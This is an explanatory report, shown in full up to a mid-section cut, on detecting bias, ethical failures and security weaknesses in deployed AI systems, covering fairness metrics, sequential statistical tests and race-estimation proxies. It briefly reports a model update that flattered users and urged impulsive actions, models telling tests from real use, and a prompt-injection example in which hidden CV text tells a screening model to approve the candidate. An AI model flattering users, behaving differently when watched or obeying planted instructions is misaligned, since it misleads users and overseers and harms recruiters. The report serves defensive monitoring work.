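# Real-time detection of bias, ethical failures and security weaknesses in deployed AI systems

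## What a monitor watches and how it raises a flag

A monitor is software that observes an artificial intelligence (AI) system after its release, such as one that scores loan applications or answers customers, and reports or acts when a stated condition holds. It raises a flag to mark an output, action or trend that may break a rule and needs a response. The data a monitor must record and the time it must wait before raising a flag differ a good deal among bias, ethical failures and security problems.

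### Why tests before release leave the question open

Developers usually test a system before they release it, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. A good score is a weak guide to how the system will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 experts, calls this the "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, because a model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Benchmarks also miss faults that appear only in conversation. In one experiment it describes, researchers tuned language models (systems that generate text) to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of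 more reliable versions. No one can write tests for every use people will find for a general-purpose system. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such miss in unusual detail. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The release ran from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the fault clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

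Live use exposed the model's flattery within days, but an earlier small trial with real users had missed it because the trial's measures, such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns, did not track flattery in enough detail. People tend to like being agreed with, so a flattering answer can still earn a thumbs-up. Watching real traffic therefore helps only if the monitor measures the fault in question.

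Bias is hard to detect before release partly because tests depend on guesses about who will use a system and how. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that observing actual use can reveal biases those tests would miss. The outside data sources and other automated systems that a deployed model interacts with also matter, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Yet only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

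### NIST's definition and six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation". It defines monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes studies of how widely people adopt AI or how it affects the economy. The definition is still broad enough to include field studies and incident reports as well as software that raises flags.

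The team based its categories on a literature review and three workshops. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, included 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. An early draft of the categories drew partly on groupings that three language models produced from the paper abstracts. Staff then revised the draft after criticism from the workshops, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The categories reflect what practitioners and researchers talk about, but they do not measure how often each kind of failure happens.

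| Category | Guiding question | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Falling accuracy, changes in incoming data |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Downtime, speed |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and high quality? | Flattery of users, manipulative design |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attacks, deceptive behaviour by the system |
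| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Breaches of law or of an acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm that falls more heavily on some groups |

Security has its own category, but bias and ethical failure do not. Unequal harm comes up under large-scale impacts, where one workshop participant asked how to make sure that certain groups were not suffering a disproportionate share of adverse events. But if a lender's system wrongly refused more women than men, the lender might also be breaking the law, which falls under compliance, and if the cause were lower accuracy for women, the problem would fall under functionality too. Ethical failures are also spread across categories, with breaches of an acceptable-use policy under compliance and flattery under human factors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories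 overlap. An organisation that assigned each category to a separate team could easily leave nobody responsible for bias.

### Three kinds of system

What a monitor can record depends on what the system produces. Some systems make decisions about people, such as a bank's model that estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a welfare office's model that selects claims for investigation. Each case ends in a number or a yes or no, so the decisions are easy to count. It is harder to know whether they were right. For example, the bank learns who repays only months or years later, and it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

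There is rarely one correct answer to compare a chatbot's response with, and the same question can produce different responses. A monitor therefore has to evaluate the meaning of the text, often with a guard model, which is a classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs against a written policy.

An AI agent might create files, take actions on websites or hand tasks to other agents, with little human oversight. The monitor needs a record of these actions because the agent's final message can look harmless even if an earlier action was harmful. The agent's autonomy also leaves people less time to step in before a failure does damage.

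Real products mix these types. A hiring tool may use a language model to read CVs and score candidates, then book interviews based on the scores.

### One record, from capture to response

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Suppose an employer runs this system with a monitor attached and receives that CV.

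The monitor first records the system's activity. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its use of tools and its calls to other software. Here that means the CV with its hidden text, the recruiter's instruction, the resulting score and any attempt to book an interview. A check for bias would also need the candidate's sex or ethnicity and, eventually, how well the people hired performed. Designers have to plan for this early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start.

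No single organisation is likely to hold all the relevant information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides it into data on how others integrate and use a model, data on use within a particular application, and reports of impacts and incidents. The company that built the language model may have the integration data and the employer the application data, while incident reports may reach either of them through a complaint. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) sets out a similar split for health care, in which developers track changes in the algorithm's behaviour and the stability of the system, while the organisations that adopt a professional tool check whether it is safe in the clinical workflow.

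Next the monitor turns the record into a score. A classifier trained to recognise planted instructions might give this CV 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an invented figure). A bias monitor might instead compute the gap between the interview rates of men and women over the last thousand CVs.

The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. If the employer has set the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags the CV. A lower threshold would catch more planted instructions but also flag more innocent CVs, so choosing one requires a judgment about whether a missed instruction or a false flag is worse. Participants in NIST's workshops said the field still needs to establish baselines and the deviations from them that should trigger a review.

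The last step is to respond to the flag. The software might withhold the CV's score, send the file to a human recruiter or alert the security team. If the flag concerns a trend over many records, there may be no single item to block. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of training material on a European Union site, suggests using thresholds to decide whether to retrain a model or return to an earlier version.

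An inline check completes all of this before the output or action takes effect. The same chapter gives the example of a filter that scans a chatbot's answer for personal data and blocks it before the user sees it. Inline checks require extra computing and add some delay. After-the-fact review examines logged activity minutes to months later. It cannot undo an interview that the tool has already booked, but it can use evidence that did not exist at the time, such as the outcome of a loan or a pattern across a thousand other decisions. An inline check can scan a CV for hidden instructions today, and a review of interview rates can include the same CV next month.

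How fast an inline check must be depends on how soon the system's output is needed. Some models make predictions in batches and store them for later use. If a welfare office runs its model overnight to list claims for investigation, even a slow check can finish before an investigator sees the list. A chatbot answers on demand, so the user has to wait while the check runs.

### What counts as bias, an ethical failure or a vulnerability

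Bias is usually a property of many decisions together. A bank's refusal to lend to one woman does not show whether her sex played any part, but a pattern across thousands of applicants might. Rao and colleagues quote a question from earlier work on incident databases about harm that is spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes one remedy, in which members of the public would report experiences they felt were problematic and an evaluator would combine the reports over time. Nobody filing a report would need to prove a pattern. Some single outputs are biased by themselves, such as a chatbot's answer that insults an ethnic group, and a monitor can flag these without waiting for a second case.

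An ethical failure is a breach of a stated norm, so someone must first write the norm down. A classifier can check "Do not comment on a candidate's age" much more easily than "Treat candidates with respect." Someone must also test whether the system follows the norm. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-deployment evaluations specifically tracked it. People will also disagree about what the norm should be. A flag can show that an output seems to break the operator's rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

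A security vulnerability is a weakness that exists whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The hiring tool has one from its first day, because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no firm boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the text of the CV. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them. In the CV example, the recruiter is the victim. A jailbreak instead comes from the user, who writes an input designed to make the model break its own rules.

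A running monitor mostly detects attempted attacks. A month without flags could mean that the system is sound, that nobody attacked it, or that the monitor missed the attacks. Finding the underlying weaknesses requires a deliberate search. In red-teaming, people or an automated system play the attacker; bug bounty programmes reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. An attacker will probably need several tries to get a prompt injection right, and David C suggests that logs of failed tool calls could reveal these early attempts. David C doubts that prompt injection can be completely cured and puts more weight on limiting what a misled system can do.

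### Two measures of fairness

A monitor needs a numerical measure of bias to raise a flag. The two best-known definitions compare protected groups, which are groups defined by a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, on which discrimination is illegal or suspect. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out both, using lending as an example. In the notation used here, Ŷ = 1 if the bank approves a loan, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay it, and A is the applicant's group, 0 or 1. P stands for probability, and the bar (|) means "given that".

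Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and separately among those who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. In practice a monitor allows some tolerance, because two measured rates almost never match exactly. The definitions give different results on the invented figures below.

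| Invented loan decisions | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 32 (80%) | 48 (80%) |
| Would default | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among those who would default | 12 (20%) | 8 (20%) |
| All approvals | 44 (44%) | 56 (56%) |

The bank satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points. It would also fail the "80% rule" from US discrimination law, which compares approval rates as a ratio, because 44 divided by 56 is about 0.79.

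Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds, and the table can illustrate both. First, a bank can violate parity by predicting perfectly. If it approved only the people who would repay, 40 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, its parity gap would grow to 20 points. Second, a bank can satisfy parity while harming one group. If it approved 56 people in each group, its parity gap would be zero even if all 56 in group 1 went on to repay and all 56 in group 0 went on to default.

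Parity is more practical to monitor because its formula contains no Y, so the bank can calculate it on the day of the decision. To calculate equalized odds, the bank has to wait for repayment data, which it never gets for refused applicants. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, compares only the people who would repay. All of these measures use only group, decision and outcome, and Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics of this kind even though their causes, and our intuitions about their fairness, differ. A flag on any of these measures is therefore a reason to investigate the cause.

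### Errors in the monitor and changes in the world

Monitors make mistakes too. A false positive in the loan table is an approved applicant who would default, but for a monitor it is a harmless case that gets flagged. The monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. The base rate is the share of violations in all the traffic that the monitor sees. When the base rate is very low, most flags can be false alarms even if the false positive rate is small.

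A monitor that worked well at launch may become less reliable because of drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a bank might start to attract younger applicants, or a recession might mean that people with the same income and credit history as before now default more often. Comparing incoming data with the training data can reveal the change in applicants at once, but the effect of the recession shows up in the bank's error rate only as loans go bad. Overall accuracy can be a poor way to detect either kind of drift. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which tracking overall accuracy failed to detect a significant shift in data caused by COVID-19, while a dedicated drift detector caught it.

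## Statistical tests for bias in a stream of decisions

A monitor can recompute a measure of bias after every decision. Suppose a bank has approved 300 of 500 applicants from group 0 and 250 of 500 from group 1, so the gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points. If the next applicant comes from group 1 and gets the loan, that group's rate rises to 251 in 501, or about 50.1%, and the gap shrinks to 9.9 points. The monitor has to store only the number of applicants and the number of approvals for each group.

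This gap measures past decisions exactly. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that a monitor can track a running average perfectly, whatever process produces the decisions. But the bank mostly wants to know whether its model tends to favour one group, and chance can produce a temporary gap even if the model has no such tendency.

### Writing a fairness condition as a trigger

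The simplest monitors raise a flag whenever the running estimate passes a limit. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool of this kind. It uses RTLola, a language for describing what a monitor should compute from incoming data. An input stream carries one kind of fact, such as each applicant's group or the bank's decision. Output streams compute new values from the inputs. A trigger is a condition that produces a warning as soon as it becomes true. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, one half of equalized odds might look like this for the bank:

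`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: group1 ∧ ¬repaid) − approved.prob(given: ¬group1 ∧ ¬repaid)) > 0.1`

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and `approved.prob(given: ...)` is the share of applicants meeting the condition who were approved. The line compares the two groups' false positive rates. A second line, with `repaid` in place of `¬repaid`, compares their true positive rates. The older version of RTLola needed at least five output streams for the same requirement, and Baumeister and colleagues say writing them is error-prone even for experts.

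The user also has to choose whether FairMon bases its estimate on the entire history or a sliding window, such as the last 30 days. Suppose the bank treats 9,000 applicants from each group equally, and then an update opens a gap of 20 points for the next 1,000 from each. Over the full history, the gap is 2 points. A window covering the last 1,000 from each group shows the full 20-point gap, but an estimate from fewer cases varies more by chance.

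Chance matters most at the start, when a handful of cases can produce an enormous gap. The study behind the tool, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025), handles this by mixing in a prior, which is a starting guess with a chosen weight:

estimate = (matching cases + prior × weight) / (all cases + weight)

With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 100, a group whose first three cases all match gets an estimate of 53/103, or about 51%, instead of 100%. The prior matters less as real cases accumulate. In a simulated hiring system that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, the monitor began to warn continuously after about 85 time steps. It gave no warnings for a simulated system that accepted 50% of each group.

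The prior makes early false alarms rarer but does not hold them to a set rate, and the results depend heavily on its weight. In simulated university admissions, a lottery set off about 187 times as many warnings at a weight of 80 as a procedure designed to equalise acceptance rates, but about six times as many at a weight of 30. The study suggests using simulations like these to choose the settings, but this works only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real system.

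### Replaying COMPAS and reading Google Play's records

The same researchers ran their monitors on real records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The records cover screenings in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica had used them in 2016 to show that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high-risk.

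For the 2025 study, the researchers fed the records to the monitor in chronological order, as if they were arriving live. They treated any score above 6 as high risk and allowed a gap of 10 points. The monitor could not assess false positives for the first two years, because a defendant counts as a non-reoffender only after two years without a new offence. Once those outcomes began to arrive, the gap passed the limit in less than a month and stayed far above it. The researchers consider two years a small part of such a tool's working life, but a court with this monitor would still have used the scores for that long before the first warning. *FairMon* repeated the true-positive half of the test with a specification of 13 lines instead of 30.

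COMPAS was a known case of bias, so the replay shows that the monitor can catch a large gap but provides little evidence about false alarms. FairMon's second application used newer data from a public EU database, where the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. Baumeister and colleagues computed the daily share of the Google Play Store's decisions that were automated in December 2025, by the language of the content. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English, but for German it varied widely, often falling below 80% and coming close to 100% at weekends.

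They suggest that the platform may have too few fluent moderators and may rely too much on automation. The weekend pattern would fit human moderators who work on weekdays. However, the comparison measures only how much the platform automated, not whether automated decisions were wrong more often than human ones.

When the data come from someone else's database, download time also limits how close to real time a test can be. Instagram files about 5.5 million records a day, and downloading a day's records took about 111 minutes. Filtering them in the database first left about 380,000, which took 8 minutes to download.

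### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An analyst would normally use a significance test to attach an error rate to a flag. This means assuming that the system treats both groups equally and calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. An analyst who chooses the sample size beforehand and tests once at the 5% level will wrongly flag a fair system 5% of the time.

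Each time a monitor repeats a test, it has another chance to raise a false alarm. If it applies a test with a 5% false alarm rate to 20 separate batches of decisions from a fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same problem arises when the monitor retests one growing set of decisions, which statisticians call "peeking". The chance of a false alarm then rises more slowly because the tests overlap, but it keeps rising for as long as the monitor runs.

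In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) ran a permutation test on one batch of decisions after another, using real data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. The test reshuffles the group labels many times to see what gaps chance can produce. Without a correction for repeated testing, its false positive rate rose far above the intended level.

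One correction halves the permitted error with each batch. If the total is 5%, the first batch gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the fifth about 0.16%. This keeps the total error from exceeding 5%, but each test is stricter than the one before, and the corrected procedure was slow to detect unfair models when it was tried.

### Intervals that hold once and intervals that hold throughout

A monitor can also report an interval for the true gap instead of a verdict. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update this interval after every observation, and distinguishes two guarantees that the interval can have. Let δ be the permitted chance of error, say 5%.

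- A pointwise guarantee means that at any one moment, chosen in advance, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A uniform guarantee means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value at every moment, including all future ones.

The paper uses a fair coin to prove that a pointwise guarantee is much weaker than a uniform one. A monitor that estimates the coin's bias can satisfy the pointwise guarantee at every toss and still be certain to output a wrong interval eventually. A pointwise interval is therefore reliable enough for an auditor who examines the monitor's output once, on a date fixed in advance, but a bank that will act on the first alarming interval needs a uniform one.

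To estimate a gap in approval rates, the monitor matches the first applicant from group 0 with the first from group 1, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gives a difference of 1, 0 or −1, and the average difference estimates the gap. The pointwise interval extends on each side of this average by

√(2 ln(2/δ) / t)

after t pairs. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 pairs, that is about 8.6 percentage points. The paper's formula for the uniform version gives about 19 points.

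Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of 10 points and flags only when the whole interval lies above 10. If the measured gap holds steady at 20 points, the pointwise monitor flags after about 740 pairs and the uniform one after about 3,700. The uniform monitor needs the extra applicants so that the bank can check the interval after every decision. This extra requirement grows very slowly as the record lengthens, but it is considerable at these sample sizes.

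Both guarantees depend on assumptions about the system. Henzinger and colleagues model it as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In their lending example, an applicant arrives from one of the groups, the bank approves or refuses the loan, a borrower repays or defaults, and the next applicant arrives. The monitor does not need to be given the probabilities, but they must stay the same, and every state must keep recurring.

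If the monitor cannot observe part of the state, such as the applicant's credit score, it needs stronger assumptions. The chain must already have settled into its long-run pattern, and the user must supply an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before its starting state stops mattering. A cautious limit can make the monitor useless. In one simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the calculated limit was about 170,000 steps. After about 700 million steps, the interval still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible gap. Cutting the margin of error from 1 to 0.1 would have taken about a trillion observations.

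The monitors are fast enough for real-time use. When every state was observable, updates took between 13 and 54 microseconds on average on a 2017 laptop, depending on the complexity of the fairness measure. With hidden states, the averages were 18 and 47 microseconds. These experiments all used the pointwise version on simulated data, covering lending, college admissions and a standard mathematical example. The evidence for the uniform guarantee is a proof and a comparison of interval widths for a simulated coin.

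### Testing by betting

A sequential test stays valid even when someone checks it after every observation. Chugg and colleagues build one for fairness by imagining a bettor who doubts that a bank is fair and bets on its decisions before seeing them. If the bank is fair, the bets should not make money over time, so large winnings are evidence that it is unfair.

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each pair of applicants, let Y₀ be 1 if the bank approves the one from group 0 and 0 if it refuses, and define Y₁ the same way for group 1. The bettor chooses a stake λ before seeing the pair, and the decisions then multiply the wealth by

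1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

With λ = 0.4, the wealth grows by 40% when the bank approves only the applicant from group 0 and shrinks by 40% when it approves only the one from group 1. It does not change when both get the same answer. Over four pairs, the wealth might change as follows.

| Pair | Group 0 | Group 1 | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.40 |
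| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.4 | 1.18 |

The monitor raises a flag when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of ever flagging a fair system. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Nine pairs in a row that favoured group 0 would reach it, since 1.4⁹ is about 20.7.

The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% over the monitor's whole life, even if someone checks the wealth after every pair. If both groups have the same approval rate, Y₀ − Y₁ averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 and the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the game lasts. If the bettor had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a plan to stop there would have an expected value above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

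How soon an unfair bank gets flagged depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the bank approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. A pair then favours group 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and group 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Because the wealth multiplies, the quantity to follow is its logarithm, which rises on average by

0.36 ln(1.4) + 0.16 ln(0.6) ≈ 0.039

per pair. Reaching 20 requires a total rise of ln(20), or about 3.0, so average growth gets there in about 76 pairs. With approval rates of 52% and 48% and a stake of 0.08, the same calculation gives about 1,900 pairs. The gap is a fifth as large, and the wait is about 25 times as long. The paper proves a similar relation for its own procedure, in which the expected wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

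Those two stakes are close to the best for their gaps, but someone who did not know the gap could choose badly. A stake of 0.4 against the bank with rates of 52% and 48% would typically lose money, because the 40% losses outweigh the slightly more frequent gains. A stake of 0.08 against the bank with rates of 60% and 40% would make money but take about 210 pairs instead of 76.

Chugg and colleagues therefore adapt the stake. It starts at zero, and after each pair an algorithm called Online Newton Step updates it using the results so far and keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet that the bank favours group 1. The guarantee against false alarms still holds because each stake depends only on earlier pairs.

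A real bank is unlikely to have exactly equal approval rates, and a bettor who plays long enough would eventually detect even a trivial difference, so the paper offers a version with a tolerance ε. The bettor splits the starting money between two games, one betting that group 0's advantage exceeds ε and the other that group 1's does. Each game has to reach 2/α, or 40 when α is 0.05. The time needed to confirm a gap now depends on how far it exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, a gap of 12 points takes far longer to confirm than one of 20.

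Auditors often have to work with data collected for another purpose, which may over-represent some applicants. If they know how likely each kind of applicant was to enter the data, they can weight the decisions to correct for this, although the test then takes longer to detect bias. When Chugg and colleagues sampled the insurance data unevenly by region, the test took longer to flag the unfair model but kept its false positive rate within the limit.

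Across the three datasets, the betting test almost always detected an unfair model sooner than the permutation tests at the same false positive rate. Some of the gaps between groups were modest, at about 3 percentage points in the credit data and 6 in the insurance data, measured among people with the same favourable outcome. The datasets describe real people, but the researchers trained the models themselves, so the results do not come from a system in use.

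### When the system or the population changes

In another experiment on the census data, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the change, and its guarantee held. The corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its 10% limit on the false positive rate because it assumes that the order of the data does not matter. The proof that the betting test eventually detects a gap applies only if the gap persists, so the test may miss a gap that closes after a few weeks.

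Every method needs some assumption about how the decision process can change. Cano and colleagues show this with a process that produces one result every time until an unknown moment and the opposite result every time after it. However long the record of identical results, the switch may come next, so no monitor can predict the long-run average. A bank's model rarely behaves this way, but a vendor's update can change its behaviour overnight, and a guarantee that assumes fixed probabilities does not cover decisions made after such a change.

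A bank's decisions can also change the people it will decide about later. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) considers a bank that lends at equal rates to the eligible members of each group. If one group is poorer, more of its borrowers may default. The defaults lower their credit scores and widen the original difference between the groups, even though the approval rates could look fair throughout.

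Their monitor tracks the difference between the groups' average credit scores. It works without the bank's policy, but it requires a rule for how each event changes a group's average. For example, if a repaid loan adds one point to a person's score, it adds 1/N to the average of a group of N people. The monitor tracked the difference closely in simulated lending, where the researchers knew this rule exactly, but a real bank would have to estimate it.

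### Adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a simpler method that looks for sustained change. At regular intervals the monitor measures the gap, x, subtracts an allowance, k, and adds the result to a running score that cannot fall below zero:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Suppose k and h are both 0.1, and four monthly gaps are 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.16.

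| Month | Gap (x) | x − k | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.13 (alarm) |

A monitor that compared each month separately with a limit of 0.1 would have flagged the second month, when the excess was small enough to be chance. With a limit of 0.2, it would never have flagged anything. CUSUM raises an alarm only once the excesses add up to enough. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long good period does not offset a later problem, whereas in an average over the full history it can.

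The drawback of CUSUM is a weaker guarantee against false alarms. If a fair system's measured gap fluctuates enough, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Users therefore describe it by its average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm, and by its delay in detecting a real change.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied CUSUM to models that had already received a fairness correction, which sets a different cut-off score for each group after training. The study tested the correction in eight evaluations, using seven independent sources of real data, in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The correction narrowed the approval gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the original gap was below 0.05. Because a correction can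 introduce a problem, there is reason to keep measuring after applying one.

Narla's monitor used an allowance of 0.11 and an alarm limit of 0.1. With these settings, which differ slightly from those in the table, the same four gaps would bring the score to exactly 0.10, just short of an alarm. For each model, Narla simulated 30 readings, in which the gap eventually drifted 60% of the way back from its corrected value to its original one.

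The monitor distinguished models that had never met the 0.1 limit from models that met it at first and later exceeded it. A model whose gap is still 0.25 after correction sets off the alarm at its first reading. When correction reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.05, the gap drifts back to 0.26, well above the allowance. When correction reduces it from 0.15 to 0.02, it drifts back only to 0.098, so the model's score stays at zero, which is correct because the gap remains under the limit. The simulation fixed the size and shape of each drift in advance. Narla presents it as a proof of concept and did not observe drift in a live system.

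An alarm limit that suits one population may also fail in another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM monitor that tracked differences in error rates between groups, using simulated patients for 16 disease-prediction tasks. At their reference setting, it produced 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. The results depended far more on the simulated patient cohort than on the disease being predicted. The false alarms and seven of the eight misses came from different cohorts. A hospital that copied another hospital's limit could therefore get frequent false alarms or miss real changes, and it would not know which until it had studied its own patients.

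### Small groups and silent failures

Figures for small groups may be unreliable even when the overall sample is large. In Narla's study, five of the 14 large gaps did not improve after the correction. All five did improve when the analysis either required a minimum group size or set the cut-offs on data that the model had not trained on.

A comparison of error rates between groups can rest on much less data than the group sizes suggest. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, 400 of them from one minority, for a disease that affects 5% of each group. Only patients who have the disease count toward the true positive rate, so a monitor can compare just 20 people from the minority with 480 others. If the model normally catches 80% of cases, a single test at the 5% level has a minimum detectable effect of about 26 percentage points, meaning the real gap must be at least that large for the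 test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A model that caught 80% of cases in the majority and 65% in the minority would probably pass.

Roy and colleagues found that this limit affected their audit's results. They compared simulated patients on 15 characteristics, including ethnicity, insurance, income and housing, and counted how often each showed a statistically significant gap. The size of the gap predicted these counts only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match). When they divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect, the correlation rose to 0.78. The two characteristics that never reached significance for any disease had the smallest gaps relative to what the test could detect. The significant findings from such an audit therefore depend partly on which groups have enough data.

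Sequential tests also need many decisions when one group is small. The betting example with rates of 52% and 48% needed about 1,900 pairs, and each pair needs someone from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of applicants, the bank would have to process about 38,000 applications. Chugg and colleagues allow the monitor to average several decisions from the larger group in each round, which reduces the noise from that group but not from the smaller one. The monitor must also know each person's group, which many organisations do not record.

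*KAISEN* reports a second kind of failure, which more data would not fix. Part of its audit tries to explain a gap by checking whether the model relies on proxies, which are inputs such as neighbourhood that stand in for a protected trait. When the researchers told the audit which columns were proxies, it diagnosed all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and nothing in its output indicated a fault. Roy and colleagues note that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. They could tell these apart only because they had simulated the patients and so knew the right answer.

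## Monitoring bias without group labels, outcomes or full access

A bank cannot compare approval rates across groups, with the betting test or any other method, unless it knows each applicant's group. To compare error rates, it also has to know who would have repaid. An outside auditor also needs access to the bank's decisions. Many operators and auditors lack at least one of these inputs, and the substitutes they use can change the result.

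### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US lenders may not discriminate by race, and for most loans they generally may not ask applicants their race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, trace this to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it. Mortgages are the exception, because a separate law requires lenders to record and report applicants' race. For other consumer loans, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, turned to estimating applicants' race, and it explains its approach in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*.

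The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US lending, many of whom described BISG as an industry standard. Meta uses a version of it for housing ads.

BISG combines two census figures for each group: the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and the share of the group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area. With r for the group, s for the surname and g for the area, the formula is

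P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1. For an invented applicant, the calculation might go as follows.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members living in this area, per million | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 20 | 14 | 35% |
| Black | 25% | 100 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 20 | 1 | 2.5% |

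The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but the address makes it more likely that they are Black.

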